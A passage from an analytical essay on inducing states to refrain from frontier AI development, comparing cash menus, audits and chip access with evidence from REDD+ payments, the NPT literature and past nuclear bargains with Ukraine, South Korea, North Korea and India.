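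Another approach is to publish a menu of offers and let states sort themselves by what they choose. If the offers differ only in the amount of cash, every state will pick the largest, and the choice won't distinguish one kind of state from another. The options have to differ in some way that suits one kind of state better than another.

The buyer might, for example, offer a menu that lets states choose how much to give up. Suppose half-restraint, such as a cap on the size of training runs, halves both the price and the risk removed. A 2% state would accept $10bn for it. But a minor state could take the same $10bn for half-restraint that costs it only $0.5bn, so the buyer would have to offer it $10.5bn to choose full restraint instead. The menu would cost $1,150bn and remove one point of risk. Compared with a uniform $1bn offer, each extra point would cost $2,100bn, the same as when the buyer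 raised the uniform offer to $20bn. With these numbers, the buyer learns which states are which but saves no money.

Tying the larger payment to an audit works better. Suppose the buyer offers each state a choice between $1bn at once and an audit of its chips, researchers and existing models. A state that chooses the audit pays a $1bn deposit and receives $23.3bn if the auditors judge it a plausible entrant, or nothing if they don't. If the auditors recognise a 2% state 90% of the time and mistake a minor state for one 5% of the time, a 2% state can expect an average of $20bn from the audit after paying the deposit. A minor state can expect less than $0.2bn, so it does better to take the $1bn. The buyer pays about $300bn in all, the same as if it had known every state's price from the start.

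*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) analyses similar menus, in which people who privately know their chance of passing a trial choose between different fees and rewards. Getting them to reveal what they know generally costs the payer something, but a well-designed menu can make that cost as small as the payer likes. Governments would be harder to deal with. If the auditors were wrong about one minor state in five, the deposit would have to rise to about $4.4bn and the reward to about $27bn, and few finance ministers would risk a deposit that large on a foreign inspection. One in ten of the genuine 2% states would also fail the audit, lose its deposit and probably go back to building.

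An audit is unnecessary for most countries. In the numerical examples of *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection* (2026), a menu does better than a single contract, but the advantage is small when the buyer is nearly certain which type it faces. Saint Lucia, for example, is clearly not about to train a frontier model. The buyer could keep audits for perhaps a few dozen countries whose prospects are in doubt.

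Uniform offers also have an advantage when states can hide what they want. Thompson and Verdier cite an argument by the economist Bård Harstad that governments in separate talks delay revealing their wishes, which makes the talks longer and costlier. A treaty that treats every state alike removes the reason to hold back, because nothing a state reveals will change what it gets. This also favors giving the minor states a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, though posturing by a 2% state is probably worth tolerating.

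### What the AI proposals offer

The main published proposals for AI agreements rely more on access to technology than on cash as an inducement, and none specifies how much to offer any particular state.

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other countries. They would encourage the rest to join with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and turn to economic sanctions if that failed. AI chip sales would carry a presumption of approval for members and of denial for non-members. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, inside or outside the agreement. These include, as a last resort, cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware.

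Most of these terms are the same for every member, but two could vary. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would decide each transfer of chipmaking equipment according to the risk that the recipient might divert it or leave the agreement. This risk matters more for equipment than for chips because a factory can keep producing for many years. Scher and colleagues also recognise that countries with substantial economic and military resources will join only if it suits their interests, and they leave seats on the council open to negotiation. A seat would be a tailored inducement, though they don't describe it as one. To guard against a member taking the chips and leaving, they would require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the member would have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

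O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that members could still develop frontier AI but would have to regulate it to common safety standards and help keep non-members from getting dangerous systems, which is a weaker demand than restraint. In return, the states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. O'Keefe doubts that one package would suit everybody and suggests letting recipients choose from a list that could include subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training and cash. States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and perhaps on cloud computing.

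O'Keefe tailors this offer to what each country needs and pays little attention to what each could build. The benefits are partly meant to compensate members for the burden of regulation, but countries with no frontier developers have almost nothing to regulate, so the largest benefits would tend to go where the burden was lightest. That is reasonable if the aim is to spread prosperity, which O'Keefe considers both a moral imperative and a way to compete with Chinese development offers. It would do little to win over a rich country with a promising AI company. The list of benefits might still provide useful information, since a government that turned down everything except computing capacity would be worth watching.

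In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes chips the only inducement. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, suppliers would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. As in O'Keefe's plan, members could keep developing AI under supervision. The arrangement needs active support only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Because each generation of chips is soon out of date, a country could not stockpile enough to become independent of the suppliers for long.

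| Proposal | What members promise | Who benefits most | Who faces pressure | How it treats states with different odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | To halt progress towards superintelligence | Members that want chips for permitted uses | Non-members and violators, with force as a last resort | Case-by-case equipment transfers and negotiable council seats |
| O'Keefe | To regulate frontier AI and prevent its spread | Mainly members in the Global South | Non-members, through export controls | Benefits vary with need, and odds play no part |
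| Belfield | To meet international safeguards | Members that import advanced chips | Countries that fail the safeguards | The same rule for all, but it matters most to large chip buyers |

None of the three discusses selection directly, but offering access to chips solves part of the problem. A uniform cash payment is worth the same to every country, whereas access to advanced chips is worth most to the countries that want a lot of them. Suppose access is worth $15bn to a 2% state and almost nothing to a minor state. A further $5bn in cash would then be enough to bring in the 2% states. Even paying that sum to all 110 states would cost $550bn instead of $2,200bn. The threat of losing access is selective in the same way, since it barely affects a country that was never going to build a large data centre. Belfield estimates that the chips in question make up less than one in 400,000 of all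 chips, so the rule would have little effect on most countries.

Fifteen billion dollars may be optimistic, however. A plausible entrant wants chips largely to train advanced models, and the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would forbid the largest training runs. The offer is also weakest against a country that can make its own chips. Belfield judged in 2024 that independence from the existing suppliers was years if not decades away, but if Bessent is right, China has since bought few of the Nvidia chips available to it while it builds up its own supply. Some of the countries that value access most may also resent the conditions. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might, but suggests no additional offer to win them over.

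American think tanks have come closer to separating such countries from the rest, though with a different aim. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers for chip exports and using chips as leverage in separate deals with "geopolitical swing states". Tiers are a compromise between uniform and tailored offers. In the example, two tiers at $1bn and $20bn would cost the same $300bn as individual bargains if the buyer placed every state correctly. Each minor state placed in the upper tier by mistake would cost an extra $19bn, while a 2% state placed in the lower tier would refuse, leaving a tenth of a point of risk.

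The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) proposed wider access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce demand for national frontier computing. It also proposed special partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The two countries would get secure data centres but accept safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in AI computing. These partnerships single out countries by what they might be able to build, but their purpose is to keep the United States ahead, and both Gulf states would end up with more computing power than before.

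## Whether states that joined the nuclear treaty would have abstained anyway

An inducement achieves nothing if the state that accepts it would have held back anyway. *Additionality* is the part of a state's restraint that would not have happened without the inducement. The earlier examples accounted for this with a state's frontier odds. A state with odds of 2% would stay out anyway 98 times in 100, so paying it changes the outcome only in the other two. But somebody has to estimate those odds, and nobody can observe what a state that took the money would have done without it.

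Norway's payments to Guyana for protecting its rainforest show how much can depend on the estimate of what would have happened anyway. In 2009 the two governments agreed to measure Guyana's performance against a "reference level" of 0.45% of its forest cleared each year, the average of an estimate for Guyana (0.3%) and one for tropical countries that were losing forest (0.6%), according to their *Joint Concept Note on REDD+ cooperation between Guyana and Norway* (2009). Guyana had actually cleared an average of 0.022% a year over two decades. In 2011 the governments cut the level to 0.27% and agreed that payments would shrink if clearing rose above 0.056%, the latest annual figure, and stop at 0.1%, as Stabroek News reported in *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011). Norway had offered up to $250m and paid about $220m, according to NICFI's *Historic breakthrough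 for the forest carbon market*. *The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* (2022) argues that the inflated level all but guaranteed success while people went on using the forest as before. Roopsind and colleagues' *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss* (2019) compared Guyana with a "synthetic Guyana" modelled on similar countries, and concluded that the programme cut tree loss by 35% and saved 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2010 and 2015. Even if that is right, the reference level greatly exaggerated the effect. On the 15 million hectares in the agreement's own worked example, clearing 0.056% instead of 0.27% would count as saving about 12 million tonnes in a single year.

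### Why almost everyone complies

The nuclear treaty's high compliance rate is also misleading, because most members could not have built a bomb anyway. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), names five members that secretly pursued nuclear weapons: Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq. More than 190 countries have signed the treaty, so on that count about 97% kept their promise. If only 40 members could realistically have built a bomb, and the five cheats were among them, then one in eight of those 40 cheated. The figure of 40 is only an illustration, but any plausible number would put compliance well below 97%.

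The general version of this argument comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were replying to what they call the managerial school, scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even with little enforcement. These scholars attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances, so they favored technical help and greater transparency over punishment.

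Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high, but they argue that most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. A state then gains almost nothing by cheating, so it takes little to deter it.

They compare the managerial scholars to a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears roughly the same small number of mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts without accounting for the difficulty of what each orchestra played.

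For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call the *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far a treaty moves states from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The more they agree to cut tariffs, the more each can gain by cheating, and that gain grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

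Downs and colleagues treat depth as a property of the treaty, but the same treaty can be shallow for some members and deep for others. The NPT required almost no change from Saint Lucia, and might have required a great deal from a country with reactors, nuclear engineers and a hostile neighbour. An agreement on frontier AI would also require more of some members than of others. If a hundred minor states joined along with a dozen that could plausibly develop frontier AI, the compliance rate would mostly reflect the behaviour of the minor states, and several years without a violation would be a poor reason to relax inspections of the dozen.

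Downs and colleagues object to using states' good record of compliance with shallow treaties to predict how states will behave under demanding ones. They see nothing wrong with shallow treaties themselves.

### Screening and constraining

A treaty constrains a state if joining changes how the state behaves, and merely screens states if those that join would have behaved the same way anyway. Members comply in both cases, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

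Political scientists have debated the same question about currency rules. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions with foreigners. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) uses data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for those that had not.

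Crediting the treaty with the whole 50-point difference would be a mistake, because governments chose whether to join. Von Stein compares this to testing a drug by letting sick and healthy people choose whether to take it, then comparing their health. More of the sick would take it, so the drug could look harmful even if it helped. Treaties usually look more effective than they are, because the governments already inclined to comply are the ones that sign.

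The timing suggests that this happened with Article VIII. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Over those last four years, they behaved much like countries that had already signed, once the analysis allowed for other differences. The IMF encouraged this by urging countries to remove their restrictions before signing.

Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as national income. It is much harder to adjust for a government's determination to open its economy, which could lead it both to sign and to comply. Von Stein's paper uses two linked equations, one to predict which countries sign and one to predict how they behave. If countries that sign unexpectedly also comply unexpectedly well, the method attributes this to unmeasured traits of those countries and estimates a smaller effect for the treaty. In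 2000 Beth Simmons had estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. The new method gave 13 points, and von Stein concluded that the legal commitment did little to constrain governments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign, but once they have signed, breaking their word could damage their reputation. They add that a country may remove its restrictions early because it wants to sign, in which case the treaty changed its behaviour before it signed.

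They also dispute the statistics. When they switched off the new model's correction for hidden factors, the estimated effect rose by only about four points. Most of the drop from 27 to 13 therefore came from other choices, especially how the model allowed for the time since a country last had restrictions. They also found a more basic fault in the equation that predicts who signs. It included a marker for countries that had already signed, which is nearly the same as the outcome it was meant to predict.

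Their own method was matching, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. They matched countries on their restrictions over the previous four years and on many other characteristics, including openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which they took as signs that a government was determined to liberalise. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their counterparts, though the range of uncertainty is wide, from about 4 to 43 points.

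Simmons and Hopkins seem to have the stronger argument about the IMF. Even on the smallest estimate they discuss, a country that had lifted its currency restrictions a year earlier had an 11% chance of bringing them back if it had signed and a 24% chance if it had not. But their method, matching, has two weaknesses that matter more for weapons. It assumes that countries with similar recorded characteristics also want the same things, and governments try much harder to hide an interest in nuclear weapons than their views on currency controls. It also needs similar countries outside the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins could find matches for only 42 to 47 of their 66 signatories, and the estimate doesn't cover the rest.

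A government may shut down a project before signing an agreement either to qualify for a payment or because it had already lost interest. Only in the first case has it responded to the inducement, so anyone paying for restraint would need to know why it stopped.

### The evidence on the NPT

In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. Supporters of the NPT give it much of the credit, while sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts argue that the treaty resulted from states' restraint rather than causing it.

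A simple comparison of members with non-members can't settle this. Suppose capable states have a 5% chance of pursuing a bomb in any given year, whether or not they have joined, and minor states have no chance at all:

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Minor states | 80, each with a 0% chance | None |
| Capable states | 20, each with a 5% chance | 10, each with a 5% chance |
| Average chance | 1% | 5% |

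In this example, members pursue the bomb a fifth as often as non-members, even though the treaty has no effect. Something like this sorting of states by their interest in the bomb did happen, since India, Israel and Pakistan all stayed out of the NPT and built nuclear weapons.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the possibility that members would have abstained anyway, using data from 1970 to 2000. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes their method. They treated each country in each year as a separate observation. They estimated a state's probability of ratifying the treaty to capture how willing it already was to commit itself, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched data, non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear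 weapons in a given year and members had a 1.14% chance, which is about five-sixths lower.

The analysis measures whether a country was pursuing weapons in a given year, so one programme that lasted ten years could count ten times. A few long programmes outside the treaty may therefore account for much of the difference. For the same reason, it would be wrong to compound these figures and conclude that half of all non-members would start a weapons programme within a decade.

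The result also depends on whether the matching captured what governments wanted. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, and reports that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But large hidden factors are plausible. If the United States and the Soviet Union pressed their allies to do without nuclear weapons, as Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue, that pressure may have led some allies both to join the treaty and to abstain. A state that wants a bomb will also try to look like one that doesn't, and matching based on appearances would then pair it with the wrong country.

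Other studies have reached different conclusions. Of 13 that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found that NPT members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. So few countries have sought the bomb that a study could easily miss a real effect. Secrecy also makes it hard to know when many programmes began and ended, and reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion. These problems weaken the tally as evidence against the treaty. They also weaken the six positive findings as evidence for it, as does the overlap in the countries they cover.

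CSIS suggests that no statistical method may be able to settle the question. To measure the treaty's effect, researchers would have to rerun history without it or find countries that had joined at random. But some governments joined because they had never wanted a bomb, while others wanted one and gave in to pressure or to the promise of nuclear technology. Their signatures look the same in the data. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call questions like this "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the suspected cause is too entangled with everything else for anyone to isolate its effect.

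The treaty's inspections also helped to expose the North Korean and Iranian programmes, which allowed other governments to respond with sanctions or threats. CSIS thinks the treaty has at least made proliferation harder to do and easier to stop, and notes that no state has managed to produce nuclear weapons while remaining a member under inspection. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test. The most worrying case is Iraq, a treaty member whose programme was stopped only by the 1991 war over Kuwait. After the war, coalition forces found that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kg that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Experts later judged that it might have been less than a year from a test.

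Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is exactly right, it measures the effect of membership as a whole. Members got help with civilian nuclear power, but they also accepted inspections and faced punishment if they cheated. An inducement might have brought a state into the treaty while inspections restrained it. The estimate doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the benefits on offer, or whether larger benefits would have achieved more.

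### Did it work on states that had a choice?

If the NPT reduced proliferation, it did so by restraining states that might otherwise have sought a bomb. The average effect doesn't show whether these were advanced countries that could have built one within a few years or weaker ones whose programmes would probably have failed. Separate estimates for states able to build a weapon and for the rest would be the most useful figures for anyone offering inducements for AI restraint, but CSIS's review of the statistical literature mentions no study that provides them.

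The research on individual capable states is less encouraging than the average. The National Interest's *To Go Nuclear or Not* examines West Germany and Australia during the Cold War and concludes that the NPT had no effect on either government's decision. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975. According to the paper, joining cemented the country's non-nuclear status, but the treaty was neither necessary nor sufficient to keep it from building a bomb. These are only two cases, and both countries were American allies. A capable state with no powerful protector might have had more use for a treaty that also bound its neighbours.

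Many of the states closest to a bomb weren't in the treaty. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the countries with active weapons programmes that at first declined to join. Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after they had already turned away from weapons. Von Stein found the same order at the IMF, where governments changed their behaviour before they signed. The treaty may still have mattered, because the prospect of joining and being accepted as a responsible nuclear country may have been part of the attraction of turning away from weapons. But a simple count would include both countries as successes for the treaty, even though much of the change came before they joined.

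The treaty may have mattered most for capable states that were undecided or later changed their minds. CSIS describes a country whose leaders join with no interest in the bomb and whose later leaders regret joining. The new government could leave, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans to every country that might want to stop it. This country's promise would have looked worthless when it joined, because its value lay in binding a later government.

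This would also help reconcile the case studies with a real average effect. The treaty could have had no effect on states that had firmly decided against the bomb, and failed to stop a government as determined as Iraq's, while still restraining some states in between. That is a guess, since nobody has counted the states in between. In frontier AI, the closest equivalent would be a country with the money and engineers for a serious attempt but no settled plan to make one. Offering it inducements might be worthwhile even if its current government would abstain without them, provided that its promise came with inspections and was awkward to abandon.

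### What would count as evidence in AI

An AI agreement would provide even less statistical evidence of whether inducements work. In the earlier example, 100 states each have a 0.1% chance of reaching the frontier within the period, ten have a 2% chance and two have a 20% chance. If none of them received inducements, and their chances were independent, there would be a 47% chance that none of the 112 reached the frontier. That outcome would therefore be only about twice as likely if the inducements worked perfectly as if they had no effect.

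Even an ideal experiment among the hundred minor states would show almost nothing about whether the buyer's payments made a difference. If the buyer chose 50 of them by lottery and paid only those, it should expect 0.05 new frontier developers among the 50 unpaid states. The experiment could cost $50bn, and both groups would almost certainly finish with no new frontier developers.

An experiment on plausible entrants would be more informative, but the buyer would have to leave some of them free to build frontier AI as a comparison group, and no government worried about catastrophe would do that. If every plausible entrant signed the agreement, there would be no similar outsiders to match them with. Simmons and Hopkins had 1,634 potential comparisons for their 66 signatories and still found no match for about a third of them.

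AI also changes too fast for the kind of data used to study the NPT. Fuhrmann and Lupu could use three decades of data, over which the meaning of a nuclear weapon stayed much the same. The AI frontier keeps moving, so a promise of restraint would mean something different late in a long data series than it did at the start. AI has no agreed equivalent of the fixed quantity of uranium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. As noted earlier, even the number of frontier models from outside the United States and China depends on the definition, so a researcher could make the same agreement look like a success or a failure by changing the definition.

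The motives for concealment may also be reversed. A government that wants a nuclear weapon usually pretends it doesn't, whereas one that hopes to be paid to stay out of frontier AI has reason to exaggerate its prospects. Dezécache, Salles and Hérault (2018), in *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines*, warn of the same problem in forest protection, where countries that clear very little might forecast enormous losses to collect large payments for doing nothing. Such exaggeration would make an AI agreement look more effective than it was, because every state that stayed out would seem to have given up a serious programme.

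The treaty research still shows why a buyer should look at behaviour well before the signature. IMF members changed course about four years before signing, so a buyer that looked only at the final year could mistake a state that had lost interest for one that had never been interested, or miss a project that the government had closed in order to qualify. Chip orders, data-centre construction and past training runs would be better evidence than a national strategy, especially if the buyer collected that evidence before announcing that it might pay. It could also record at that point how likely it thought each state was to go ahead without a deal, so that nobody could quietly raise the estimate later to make the agreement look better.

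Norway and Guyana partly did this. In 2009 their estimates of Guyana's forest-clearing rate ranged from 0.1% to 0.4% a year. Norway paid for a monitoring system, which soon measured the rate at 0.056%. The two countries then lowered the reference level, but only to 0.27%, almost five times the measured rate.

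## What states with real options have charged for restraint

Several governments have bargained over giving up nuclear weapons or the means of making them. Ukraine, which had thousands of warheads on its soil, probably settled for less than the United States and its partners promised North Korea, which had enough plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs. We would expect the opposite if a state's demands rose with its chances of getting a working bomb.

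### Ukraine and its neighbours

The Soviet collapse in 1991 left Ukraine with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined, and about 2,500 smaller tactical ones. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) is the fullest account of how Ukraine gave them up. Pifer, a former American diplomat, helped negotiate the outcome and regards it as a success.

Ukraine had the warheads but not a working deterrent. The Russian and Ukrainian governments both said a missile launch required orders from Moscow as well as Kyiv. Ukrainian troops guarded the storage bunkers alone, but the Russians had removed the firing devices from the warheads. Soon after independence, Ukrainian officers and officials spent a day working out what it would take to keep the force. The warheads lasted no more than 10 to 15 years, Ukraine had no test site, and the supporting infrastructure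 would have cost billions or even tens of billions of dollars. The government never publicised this review, perhaps because doing so would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position.

Ukraine let the tactical warheads go to Russia by May 1992 and asked for compensation afterwards. It bargained much harder over the strategic warheads. In March 1993 Ukraine's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1993) reported that talks with Russia had stalled, partly over who owned the weapons. Ukraine, Russia and the United States reached a deal in January 1994, and Ukraine and Russia settled most of the details the next month.

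| What Ukraine wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| Security guarantees | Political assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain |
| The value of the uranium in the strategic warheads | Reactor fuel from Russia, starting with 100 tons of low-enriched uranium |
| The value of the uranium in the tactical warheads | $400–520m off its debts to Russia |
| The cost of destroying missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175m from the United States |

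Estimates of the total depend on what counts as payment. *Ukraine once gave up 5,000 nukes* (Smith and Talmazan, 2018) puts the American contribution at half a billion dollars. Pifer reports that in March 1994 Washington planned to give $700m, including money for economic reform as well as disarmament. Adding all $700m to the largest estimate of the debt relief gives about $1.2bn, not counting the reactor fuel.

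Most of this only covered Ukraine's costs or paid for uranium it considered its own. In return for the weapons themselves, Ukraine mainly got the security assurances and better relations with the West. It accepted so little partly because keeping the weapons would have been so expensive. Its economy was also desperate, with inflation above 10,000% in 1993, according to the Kyiv Independent. And it had already promised in July 1990, before independence, to become non-nuclear, as the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime* recounts.

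The United States applied pressure too. When President Leonid Kravchuk had second thoughts two days before the signing, Bill Clinton warned that backing out could badly damage Ukraine's relations with Washington, and Kravchuk signed. Pifer also thinks Washington's early preoccupation with the warheads may have made some Ukrainians value them more as a bargaining chip.

Kazakhstan's missiles could carry up to 1,040 warheads, almost as many as Ukraine's 1,240. The country followed Ukraine's position for a few months in early 1992 but returned to its preference for non-nuclear status by May. Belarus, with 81 single-warhead missiles, put up even less resistance. Both countries received American financial help and, in December 1994, assurances like Ukraine's.

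Ukraine differed from Kazakhstan most clearly in its relationship with Russia. Ukraine and Russia were arguing over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet, their border and Ukraine's gas debts, and in July 1993 the Russian parliament voted unanimously to declare the Ukrainian port of Sevastopol Russian. Ukraine also had the factory that built some of its missiles, so its capability differed slightly from Kazakhstan's. But Russia's claims on Ukrainian territory seem a better explanation for two years of hard bargaining.

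### What became of the assurances

The main non-financial inducement Ukraine received was the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), published in the United Nations treaty series, commits the United States, Russia and Britain to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and to refrain from using force or economic coercion against it, but does not commit them to defend it.

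The United States deliberately limited what it promised Ukraine. When a Ukrainian diplomat proposed a treaty on security guarantees in July 1993, American officials strongly resisted. They wanted to repeat commitments they had already made elsewhere and to avoid a treaty that would need Senate approval. They insisted on the word "assurance" because "guarantee" implied the kind of commitment the United States makes to its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the Americans read a statement into the negotiating record that the weaker meaning applied.

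Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The British, American and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris that March to discuss the memorandum, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (2014). Western countries imposed sanctions and sent military aid, but Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. According to Aberystwyth University's *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees* (2025), Clinton later said Vladimir Putin had told him in 2011 that Russia did not consider itself bound by the memorandum. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026, with the war still going on, Clinton wrote that Ukraine had kept its side and had every right to expect the other signatories to keep theirs.

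Keeping the weapons would not necessarily have made Ukraine safer. Pifer argues in an interview for Averre, in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, that it would not have, because most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia and Western countries would have kept their distance from a nuclear Ukraine. But the next state to consider trading a weapon for a promise will know what happened to Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign ministry now demands legally binding guarantees, according to Lawfare. A state that could plausibly enter frontier AI and feared a neighbour would probably ask for the same, and many governments that could offer money or chips could not offer such guarantees.

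### South Korea and Taiwan

In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee of South Korea worried that American troops would leave. He started a small nuclear weapons programme, and his government arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to Verdier, the United States blocked the purchase by threatening to stop supplying fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction in South Korea, and by promising to keep its forces in the country. South Korea joined the NPT in April 1975, while the French deal was still in place, and gave up the plant early the next year.

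Park had asked for new security commitments and mostly got a promise to continue the existing arrangement. Volpe (2024), in *Playing With Proliferation*, attributes this to weak capability, since South Korea could not make plutonium or highly enriched uranium once the United States cut off its imports. South Korea's dependence on Washington for defence and reactor fuel may also explain the result. The two explanations are hard to separate because dependence on foreign suppliers was part of what made the nuclear programme weak.

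It is also unclear how much of the restraint shown by states like South Korea came from the American security guarantee and how much from the troops on the ground, a question Hal Brands raises in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). A state that could offer only the guarantee might get less restraint in return.

Verdier describes Taiwan in 1975–76 as a similar case. Taiwan gave up its pursuit of the bomb under American pressure, but in the late 1980s it secretly resumed building facilities to make bomb material. The United States forced it to stop again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected. Pressure therefore secured Taiwan's restraint with few benefits in return, but it required continued monitoring.

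South Korea tried again in 2023, when it had one of the world's most advanced civilian nuclear industries and rockets it could convert to carry warheads. In January President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested that the country might need its own nuclear weapons. In April the United States agreed to strengthen its military posture against North Korea and set up a group for regular talks on nuclear matters, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. *Limited Leverage* (Panda and Volpe, 2024) describes the deal as a two-way exchange of assurances, though some people in Seoul thought it was a consolation prize.

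By the simple formula, South Korea should have been able to demand far more in 2023 than in 1975. It got somewhat more, but it still depended on the United States for protection. Its agreements with Washington had also kept it from moving beyond small experiments with enrichment and reprocessing. That may be changing, because in a joint fact sheet published in November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

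Other allies did better while their civilian nuclear programmes were growing. Volpe argues that Japanese leaders encouraged American doubts about their intentions, and joined the NPT only after the United States agreed to stronger security commitments and the return of Okinawa. West Germany wanted a share of control over NATO's nuclear forces and got a permanent seat on the committee that discusses nuclear planning. Returning Okinawa was a very large concession, though the United States had other reasons to settle a territorial dispute with an important ally.

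### North Korea

In March 1993, after inspectors caught it doing undeclared plutonium work, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended its withdrawal in June (Ford, *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*). It had a working reactor at Yongbyon, and American intelligence thought it might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In 1994 it prepared to extract more plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

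Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and promised to dismantle it eventually. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. It also promised to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready, and to move towards normal relations. The consortium that was to build the reactors later put their cost at about $4.6bn, most of which South Korea and Japan agreed to pay.

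Much of what North Korea was promised never arrived. Construction of the reactors fell years behind, and some oil deliveries were late. In 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was working on uranium enrichment, which can also produce bomb material. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and the consortium abandoned the reactors unfinished. The deal kept the plutonium programme frozen for about eight years, which had some value, but it didn't secure lasting restraint.

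Farago emphasises how badly North Korea needed the deal, since it was under sanctions and its main economic partners had begun to put profit ahead of ideology. Ukraine also needed money, but it wanted to join Western institutions and had a lot to lose by defying Washington. The United States had much less cooperation to withdraw from North Korea. North Korea's leaders also had reason to see a nuclear programme as protection for the regime, which made them much harder to persuade to give it up permanently.

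### India

India never joined the NPT. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998, and no government found an inducement that would persuade it to disarm. In Verdier's model, it is one of the states that would demand too much in return for joining.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was supposed to put non-members at a disadvantage, but it originally let them buy nuclear technology by accepting inspections only at the plant that used it. Verdier explains that the United States and the Soviet Union closed this gap by demanding inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, which removed any advantage in refusing to join.

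India announced a civil nuclear deal with the United States in July 2005, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to let its members conduct nuclear trade with India. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection and said it would continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It gave up no weapons and kept the other eight reactors closed to inspection.

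The United States wanted India as a partner in balancing China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. India therefore got one of the NPT's main rewards largely for reasons unrelated to nuclear restraint. This precedent is a serious problem for AI proposals that would offer chips to members and deny them to everyone else. The outsider with the largest market and the most useful armed forces would have the best chance of getting an exemption, and it might also be one of the most capable in AI.

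### The United Arab Emirates and G42

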